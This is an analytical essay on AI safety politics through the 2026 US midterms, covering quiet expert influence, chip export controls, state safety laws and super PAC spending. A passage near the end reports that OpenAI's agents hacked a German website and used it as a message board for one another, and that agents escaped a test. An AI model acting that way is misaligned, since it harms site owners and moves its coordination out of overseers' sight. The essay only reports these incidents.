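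The argument had changed since the moratorium. In the draft, a Republican and a Democrat agreed that the government should require outside checks on frontier developers, and most of the anger was about what the states would lose. By late September, however, Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI before the midterm elections except a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

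### Populist and pro-industry Republicans

The Republicans who fought over preemption disagree mainly about large technology companies. Sacks and Cruz see the companies as national assets in a race with China and think state laws hold them back. Hawley, Greene and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, see them as threats to workers, families and conservative speech. Blackburn and the governors fit this division less well because they were defending particular state laws.

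Some of the populists have gone further than most Democrats on AI risk itself. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing for loss of control and other dangers before release. The next month Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, signed it too.

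Democrats are divided as well. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop superintelligence, but Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress had opposed. Leading the Future set up one super PAC for each party, which suggests that the industry thinks it can win support in both but cannot count on either.

Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines among voters. In Annenberg's polls, opposition to having one in their area rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats between early 2026 and the summer. A Republican politician who is hard on AI companies therefore has voters to appeal to.

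Politicians within both parties are divided, although not evenly. A Democrat who supports strict rules for frontier models may annoy industry donors, but a Republican who does so may also have to oppose the president. Populist Republicans have twice blocked preemption in Congress but have not had the strength to pass a safety law of their own. If more of them decide that opposing Trump is not worth it, support for regulation could come to look like a Democratic position even though most Republican voters share it.

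Those who urged caution predicted that publicity would divide people by party. This has partly come true among voters, but the timing does not fit their explanation well. After the warnings of spring 2023, the parties moved closer together on Pew's measure of concern for two years. The clearest gaps date from 2026, when a Republican president was defending the industry and Democrats distrusted almost anything his government did. Publicity helped make AI important enough for the parties to fight over, but ChatGPT would have done much of that anyway.

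Voters do not yet clearly trust one party over the other on AI. In April 2026, they favoured the Democrats by 51 to 46 per cent when asked which party would handle it better (Fox News, 2026). But when AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, 39 per cent did. In October, 44 per cent told Navigator that they trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent on immigration. Many of these people have probably not thought much about AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most people have had little reason to learn what their party thinks about it.

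## Could the work have stayed quiet after ChatGPT?

Few voters put AI among their most important issues. Advocates who prefer quiet work might welcome this, because politicians can take expert advice on an obscure subject without worrying about the next election. But when voters are not paying attention, politicians often listen to experts who work for companies.

### Why companies usually win quietly

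The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely follow the law on them, so parties and legislatures mostly stay out of it and organised managers get the rules they want. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he attributes this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference rather than campaign donations. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), explains that managers know much more than policymakers do, and that reporters defer to them too. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), a chapter of the same book, Culpepper sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", meaning that managers' advantage shrinks once voters begin to care.

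According to Wikisum's summary, *The semisovereign people*, E. E. Schattschneider thought the outcome of a conflict often depends on whether somebody enlarges it. A company that can outspend its critics in private wants the argument to stay private, so its critics can improve their chances by bringing in people who have not yet taken a side. In a passage from *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that Quotewise reproduces, he observed that when businesses fight one another, the losers appeal to the government and the dominant firms resist.

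Like Culpepper's managers, quiet safety advocates rely on specialist knowledge and on officials who defer to it. AI companies have more specialists and more lobbyists, so advocates should expect to lose whenever the companies are united and paying attention. Advocates should do better if the companies notice too late, or if officials know enough to judge the companies' arguments for themselves. Even when advocates win, Schattschneider's argument implies that the losers have a reason to publicise the dispute, so advocates cannot keep it quiet just by being discreet.

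Decisions about a famous subject can still get little public attention. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles that build on Culpepper, argues that people create salience and that it is not an inherent property of a policy area. AI was constantly in the news in May 2026, when David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped talk Trump out of signing an order on AI (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that saw the government's secret testing framework (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Quiet politics therefore continued after ChatGPT, but the companies were often better placed to practise it.

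### The chip controls of October 2022

The best example of quiet work succeeding is the export controls on AI chips that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. They also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

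The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes an expert who says two organisations outside the administration did most to develop the idea: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Congress had created the commission, which recommended controls in 2021. Jason Matheny led CSET at the time, and its researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports urging America and its allies to control the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They turned their ideas into a plan with the support of the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

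The evidence of influence here is unusually good. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a public CSET brief from January 2021, had discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Buchanan has also given his own account, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He recalled that few people cared about AI while the White House was dealing with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and he was proud that the group had acted "before the whole world woke up". The group justified the controls by what the chips could do for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, so it didn't have to persuade anyone that superintelligence was coming.

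It is less clear how much credit the researchers deserve. Trump's first administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it used a rule that extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for the controls, called them "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 also made officials feel they had to act quickly. Without CSET, Washington would probably still have restricted China's chip industry in some way, but perhaps later and with less attention to AI.

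It is also uncertain whether the controls help AI safety. They were meant to preserve an American lead, which makes catastrophe less likely only if somebody uses it to be careful. Buchanan said that a lead "buys us time" and is worth nothing if the country wastes it.

Nvidia's defeat is an apparent exception to Culpepper's theory, since a large company lost on an issue that few voters had heard of, but the officials in charge were specialists who did not need Nvidia to explain chips to them. Nvidia's lobbyists also handled these officials badly. One former official told The Wire China that the company "wanted no line to be drawn", and five people said its representatives had dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024.

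Chipmaking equipment companies did better, as Culpepper would expect. They complained too, but according to one person familiar with the talks, they cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow rules would work, and kept much of their Chinese business. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart in which equipment exports doubled after the controls began.

Nvidia eventually did what Schattschneider would have expected of the losing side. In January 2025, when Biden's officials issued a much broader rule on worldwide chip sales, Nvidia publicly attacked it as "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". After Trump took office, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed to him directly. That August the administration lifted its own ban on selling certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Both parties in Congress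 had applauded the original controls, but few voters were likely to notice when Trump bargained part of them away.

### RAND, Biden's order and the institutes

Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a better test of whether quiet work could continue after ChatGPT. By then Matheny headed RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. Much of the public evidence about RAND's involvement comes from a critic, Ted Cruz, who was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter of 13 September 2024, he accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, especially the section on reporting safety tests to the government (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

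Cruz noted that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The overlap is evidence that RAND shaped the order, but the testimony came only six weeks before Biden signed, so the official may already have known roughly what the order would contain. RAND very probably helped draft the order, but it is much less certain that the order would have been weaker without its help.

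Much of this advice was not secret. Matheny had also testified to a House committee in June (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Cruz quotes an April 2024 paper in which RAND researchers warned that the White House order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump revoked the order nine months later. Quiet experts had helped to write it, but they could not supply the votes in Congress that might have made it last.

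There is less public evidence about what safety experts achieved inside the British and American AI institutes. Both institutes continued to test models after their governments removed "safety" from their names, which suggests that officials found the work useful. American draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models cited the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit, several times, but the citations don't show whether GovAI's work changed any decisions.

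The same problem affects advice to the Trump administration. When Trump asked developers in June 2026 to submit new models for review, Lawfare pointed out that the request resembled a proposal one of its contributors had published there with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. The White House may have borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently.

A commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* had taken a job at an AI company to advise people making important decisions. The commenter thought the plan had gone fairly well, but told readers they were "not going to see much evidence of that publicly". That may be true, but it also means outsiders cannot fairly compare quiet work with public campaigns, because insiders can claim successes nobody can check and keep their failures to themselves.

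### How quiet work became news

In October 2023 Politico reported on the funding for some of this work. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" by paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro stressed Open Philanthropy's billionaire backers and its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The story was part of a series on the influence of AI safety groups, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

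Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which explains its work in more ordinary terms. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes it as a response to lawmakers' difficulty keeping up with technology. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in government or think tanks. It received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

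"Covertly" was too strong for much of this. By mid-2024 Horizon had a web page introducing its fellows, which Cruz cited in his letter to RAND. But few voters or even legislators would have known who paid for a particular aide, and an unfamiliar arrangement can look like a plot when a reporter describes it.

The work also becomes harder to keep quiet as it grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 15 placements has a 5 per cent chance per year of attracting a reporter, and that one story is enough to expose the whole programme. The chance of exposure within a year is then 54 per cent.

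Public warnings about extinction probably made this a better story, but a similar one had appeared without them. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) drew attention to a Politico report that a philanthropy belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid White House science staff. Winters objected that Schmidt was helping to shape AI policy while holding large investments in AI. The charge against Open Philanthropy was much the same, although its donors wanted more safety work and not just more AI.

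Some of the scrutiny was bipartisan. In December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST, which was setting up the American AI Safety Institute, about how the agency would fund AI safety research. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee announced the letter in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

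Cruz turned the complaint about secrecy into a legal one. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal to register and disclose what they do. In a letter to the attorney general dated 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz claimed that GovAI should have registered. He listed its comments on federal policy, its appearance at a Senate forum, its staff's lobbying in Washington, and an invitation-only conference it was holding in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute. He wrote that "the American people have a right to know" which foreign actors were trying to impose regulations on American companies.

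Most of Cruz's evidence was public. He took the comments, the forum and the lobbying from GovAI's own annual report, and a British government press release had announced the conference. GovAI told Reuters that it would cooperate with the authorities if required and was "a strictly independent organisation which is committed to operating responsibly and transparently" (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). Its director, Ben Garfinkel, had co-written the 2017 warning against hasty political involvement. GovAI did not run a mass campaign, but Cruz described its work as part of a plan by the "radical left" to control speech.

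The success of 2022 eventually came under attack too. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used government records to describe how Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, which is legal. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

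Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the money does not prove that anyone instructed Buchanan.

Public campaigners face similar suspicions. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter in which six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate groups with foreign links, especially to China, that oppose data centres and other AI projects. So a group that avoids secrecy may still be accused of it. But a public group's supporters already know what it wants when the accusation comes, whereas most people may be hearing of a quiet group for the first time.

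### Three ways to stay quiet

People who say that advocates should have stayed quiet may mean any of three things:

- **No mass campaign:** Advocates would not have organised protests, popular books or open letters.
- **No extinction language:** They would have worked on policy but justified it by lesser dangers.
- **No policy work:** They would have done technical research and left the rules to others.

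An individual organisation could easily avoid mass campaigning after ChatGPT, and most of the well-funded ones did so for at least two years. But it could not keep Yudkowsky or Hinton quiet, and journalists would have wanted to interview them anyway. Avoiding campaigns would have denied opponents some of their best quotations, but RAND, Horizon and GovAI ended up in the news without campaigning.

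The subject of extinction was harder to avoid. Buchanan's group did not need to mention it in 2022, when few people in Washington were asking. A year later, Chuck Schumer asked everyone at a Senate forum for their probability of doom. If an expert who fears catastrophe dodges a senator's question about it, they appear to be hiding something, as critics already suspect.

Many researchers had also publicly estimated the chance of disaster long before they entered government. When Paul Christiano was about to join the American institute, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* used his earlier estimate of about 50 per cent against him. Declining to repeat the estimate would not have withdrawn it.

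Milder language did not always help either. Cruz did not mention extinction in his letter about GovAI. He wrote that people who worry about AI safety mean disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and he built his case on those. When an organisation leaves its main concern unstated, its critics have some freedom to attribute a different one to it.

Advocates might have removed the industry's main reason to oppose them, but only by giving up policy work. The predominant view in 2017 had been close to favoring this, but some of the field's most influential people were already ignoring it. According to a commenter in the 2023 forum discussion, Matheny co-chaired the group that wrote the government's AI research strategy in 2016 and founded CSET two years later.

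By 2023, advocates would also have lost much more by giving up policy work. European legislators were finishing the AI Act, senators were holding hearings, and companies were offering drafts to both. If advocates had withdrawn, somebody would still have written the rules, probably with more help from the companies and less attention to loss of control.

Advocates could therefore have stayed only partly quiet. Milder language and fewer campaigns would have spared them some ridicule. But once they had money and staff in government, and backed policies that companies disliked, they could not expect to remain unknown.

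### Did public groups shield the quiet ones?

Advocates might have avoided the choice by having some groups campaign while others advised officials. But opponents had little reason to see these as separate movements, because the quiet organisations often shared a donor and some of their staff moved from one to another.

The Trump administration didn't make the distinction either. In September 2026 its officials attacked effective altruism as a whole, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Forlini (2026), *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Leicht had feared this guilt by association. But the story about Schmidt suggests that donor-funded advisers would have attracted critics even if nobody had protested outside laboratories.

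The division of labour also hurt the public groups. In a forum discussion of Politico's story, one reader mentioned a complaint that many institutions connected with effective altruism refused to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so might endanger their influence with AI companies. If that is right, quiet groups protected themselves partly by withholding money from louder ones, but journalists still exposed them.

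Public attention also helped the quiet work. Buchanan estimates that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to improve its ability to deal with AI. Finding money and jobs on that scale would have been much harder for a subject nobody had heard of. This was mostly due to ChatGPT, but the public warnings gave officials another reason to want advice.

Quiet work seems to have been safest when people outside the safety movement had their own reasons to defend it. Republicans who had no interest in superintelligence wanted stronger chip controls. When Trump weakened the controls, he did so for trade reasons, not because of who had funded CSET. Biden's order lacked such outside support and did not outlast his presidency.

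Openness may also help, and it doesn't require a mass campaign. In October 2026, a month after the attacks on effective altruism, the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced new policy fellows, some of whom will work on how the government evaluates frontier models. Politico reported on much the same kind of work in 2023, but a reporter would find it hard to present publicly announced fellowships as a secret.

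## What public prominence gained, up to the 2026 elections

Defenders of publicity can point to institutions and laws that did not exist before 2023. ChatGPT would probably have led to some of them without advocates, so the most useful cases are those in which officials cited the warnings when they acted. Most of these are from Europe. In the United States, the gains came later, and alarming new models, angry electricity customers and an unpopular president also contributed to them.

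### Gains that officials linked to the warnings

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute in a speech that quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Few public warnings are so closely linked to the creation of a government body. The statement can't explain the initial funding, though. The government had set aside £100 million for the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, in April, a month after the pause letter and a month before the statement. Sunak had also met prominent advocates in private, so private advocacy deserves some of the credit. But a prime minister needs something he can quote to justify a new institute, and private briefings don't provide that.

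The European Commission's original AI Act of 2021 hardly covered general-purpose models. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act responded to the pause letter with an open letter. They thought parts of the pause letter were alarmist but shared its main concern, and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. Parliament voted for such rules two months later. But the Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for them since 2021, and national governments had agreed in December 2022 to bring general-purpose models under the Act. Publicity probably made the rules stronger and harder to drop, which mattered in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace them with codes of conduct. The rules have more legal force than any other gain, since the Commission can now restrict the sale of a model.

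Quiet work and publicity both contributed to the promises AI companies made. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. The idea came from quiet work, as Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 with advice from a testing non-profit now called METR. Publicity then helped bring about the summits, which spread the idea to companies that had shown less interest. The main weakness was that the promises were voluntary and each company chose its own limits.

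The number of people working on AI risk has also grown, from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's estimates. The field was already growing before the warnings, and ChatGPT would have attracted many of the newcomers by itself, so the warnings can account for only some of the increase.

### New York's and Illinois's laws

New York's RAISE Act at first closely resembled SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to closely resemble California's SB 53 instead. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks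 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit required by Illinois can reveal problems in a model that the company sells everywhere, so the law will in effect restore, two years late, the audits that advocates lost to Newsom's veto.

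Most state laws on AI deal with harms that voters can already see, such as deepfakes. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are different because someone first had to persuade legislators that a model could cause a catastrophe. Experts might have persuaded them privately, but they would have faced some of the world's richest companies on a subject that few voters were following, and Culpepper's research on corporate takeovers suggests that companies usually win such contests.

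These gains have outlasted Biden's executive order, the most prominent federal policy to follow the warnings. Trump repealed the order, ending the duty to report safety tests, but the British institute, the European duties and the state laws survive. The three state laws mainly require disclosure, however. None stops a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous, and Congress could still override them. Advocates of a worldwide halt have gained very little of what they asked for.

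### Extinction in the politics of 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* described AI safety as entering the political mainstream in May 2026. It attributed much of this to two new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities had made the subject more visible in Washington. That month American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) reports that in the same week the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another.

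Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax later that month, but his administration was taking them more seriously than he was. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in early October the White House unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". At its first meeting, the force commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, Hashim and Irwin report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had left loss of control off his list of risks for the American testing centre in 2025, so including it in the new study is a modest change in what the administration is willing to examine.

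Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that by the end of October a campaign advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. This was only one advertisement, but campaigns don't usually pay to broadcast messages they expect voters to ridicule, and fear of ridicule was among the main reasons for the early caution.

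The warnings of 2023 were only partly responsible for this change, because politicians were reacting to what the models had done. A defender of the caution could argue that the same incidents would have alarmed Washington more if nobody had taken sides beforehand. But officials who had heard three years of argument about loss of control could see at once why it mattered that agents had escaped from a test. Otherwise, they might have treated the incidents as an ordinary security failure.

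### What the super PACs bought

In the elections of 3 November 2026, supporters of stricter rules spent more than the industry. Gage counts $44.4 million from AI-focused super PACs that want more regulation and $27.9 million from those on the industry's side, for a total of $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Much of the money for stricter rules came from one company, Anthropic, so it is better evidence of a rich ally than of a popular movement.

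The groups that wanted more regulation also differed from each other in their aims. Public First, the main recipient of Anthropic's donations, supported candidates of both parties who favoured binding rules for frontier developers. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together were more interested in punishing politicians close to the industry. Gage calls these two groups "AI populists" because they object mainly to who controls the technology. Their donors include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party supporters.

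| Network | What it wanted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national framework | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Four won | One won and four lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat of politicians close to the industry | No targets | All six targets lost |
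| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat of politicians close to the industry | One target lost | All four targets lost |

The table covers the general-election results that Gage names, and leaves out Leading the Future's victories in safe seats. The populists defeated ten people, but the table counts eleven because both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

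Party explains these results much better than AI does. Leading the Future and Public First supported candidates in 12 of the races, and Democrats won 11 of them. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI safety, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposite candidates, and the industry's candidate, a Democrat, won. The only Republican to win was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. He also had help from the crypto super PAC Fairshake, which spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

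Super PACs can make themselves look powerful by supporting candidates who are certain to win. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future similarly spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election in safe seats. The competitive race in which it spent the most was in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

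Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records favourable to rapid AI development. This figure means little unless we know how many Republicans who won in similar districts had such records. If the proportion was the same among those winners, the figure is no evidence that the records hurt the losers.

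The two legislators best known for state AI safety bills had mixed results. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had publicly opposed the bill. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. But Micah Lasher, who won the primary, also campaigned on AI safety.

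The attack on Bores may even have helped spread the message it was meant to suppress. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. Calvin is not a neutral source, but Axios also found that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. The prominence that advocates enjoyed in 2026 therefore came partly from their opponents.

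The most useful result for advocates may be that legislators are now less afraid of the industry's money. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites Leading the Future's defeat in South Carolina as one reason to expect stronger legislation. Politicians may conclude that they have less to fear from the industry's money even if the Democratic wave would have defeated Graham anyway. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and has promised to return in 2028, when it may do better.

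### How much AI moved voters

In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a New York Times/Siena poll published eleven days before the election, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the issue most important to their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) emphasises the exit poll, while industry groups prefer the Times/Siena result.

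The two polls are compatible because their questions differed. Exit poll respondents could call several issues crucial or major, while Times/Siena respondents could name only one issue and had no list to choose from. For example, 90 out of 100 voters might call the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and 56 might say the same of AI. If all 56 care slightly more about the cost of living, nobody will name AI as the most important issue.

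Other polls also suggest that people can want a law on AI without choosing their representative because of it. *AISN #85* reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that 3 per cent considered AI the country's most important problem. When the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 per cent. But when he asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

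Neither question measured how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed building a data centre in their area, but still voted mainly for Republicans. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't separate voters worried about extinction from those worried about high electricity bills.

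A small group can still decide a close election. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argued before the vote that politics is about "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction". If 0.5 per cent of voters switch from one party to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point. That matters in a very close race but cannot explain a national landslide.

Campaigns treated AI as an issue that mattered. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. In almost half of the key House races, the party's campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the public guidance it writes for allied groups. Much of that guidance attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements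 against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). AI seems to have served as an example of things voters already disliked, including corruption and rising bills. It played a real role in the election, but that role owes little to the warnings of 2023.

### Whether anger at data centres reduces AI risk

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other projects. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans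 in the places that passed restrictions.

These votes were less affected by the Democratic wave than the races for Congress, because people were voting on data centres directly. They are also the industry's clearest defeat at the polls. But many of the measures were on the ballot because local people were already angry, so losing 40 of 41 votes does not mean the industry would lose as often in ordinary towns.

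These voters complained about electricity, water and the environment, and few seem to have been thinking about loss of control. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they were used for surveillance. When Buchanan's team explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, participants replied that those already worked well enough.

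Restrictions might still reduce AI risk. Companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models and to run the agents that increasingly do their research. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American capacity. If building slowed that much, safety researchers and governments would have more time.

However, a moratorium on new data centres does not affect existing ones, and a company short of computing power could prioritise research over customers. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, expects the laboratories to move construction to other states or countries, or into space. A local ban also treats a laboratory with excellent safeguards the same as one with none. It might lower the risk by slowing everybody down, but a town council cannot require anyone to test a model.

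Leicht predicted in 2025 that grievances like these would take over any popular movement against AI. The Future of Life Institute's response to the election partly supports his prediction. Writing for the institute, Kleinman (2026), *Statement*, declared that "the pro-human movement is winning" and accused companies of selling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centres on communities. Kleinman did not mention extinction, although the institute had organised the pause letter and still campaigns against superintelligence.

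Concern about data centres and concern about catastrophe rose in the same year, so one did not simply displace the other. Congress will hear demands for both moratoria and mandatory testing. Anger at data centres helped some Democrats to win, and many of them are more willing to regulate frontier models than the Republicans they replaced. This suggests that the anger has so far helped the prospects for such regulation, at least indirectly.

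Displacement is more likely from now on, because legislators have limited time and want results that voters will notice. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that Democrats must pass policies that affect how people feel in their daily lives. Voters would notice a lower electricity bill but not an audit of a frontier model, even if the audit prevented a disaster. If Congress passes a law on data centres in 2027 and nothing on frontier models, Leicht's prediction will have much stronger support than it does now.

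### What advocates and Democrats want next

Advocates came out of the election disagreeing about how to use their influence. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, some want to persuade AI developers to stop advancing their models, while others want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Just before the vote, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued that progress should stop immediately, starting with a unilateral pause by Anthropic or OpenAI, though he admitted that such a pause could not last long. Daniel Kokotajlo was glad that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed slowing down, but wanted him to go first. The opposing argument, essentially the one Scott Alexander made in 2022, is that restraint by careful companies gives the lead to careless ones.

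The dispute became more urgent two days after the election, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR believed most of the acceleration came from using AI in AI research. Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from the public version, so outsiders had to rely on METR's judgement. For advocates who fear that AI will soon improve itself without human help, a law that takes effect in 2028 may be too late.

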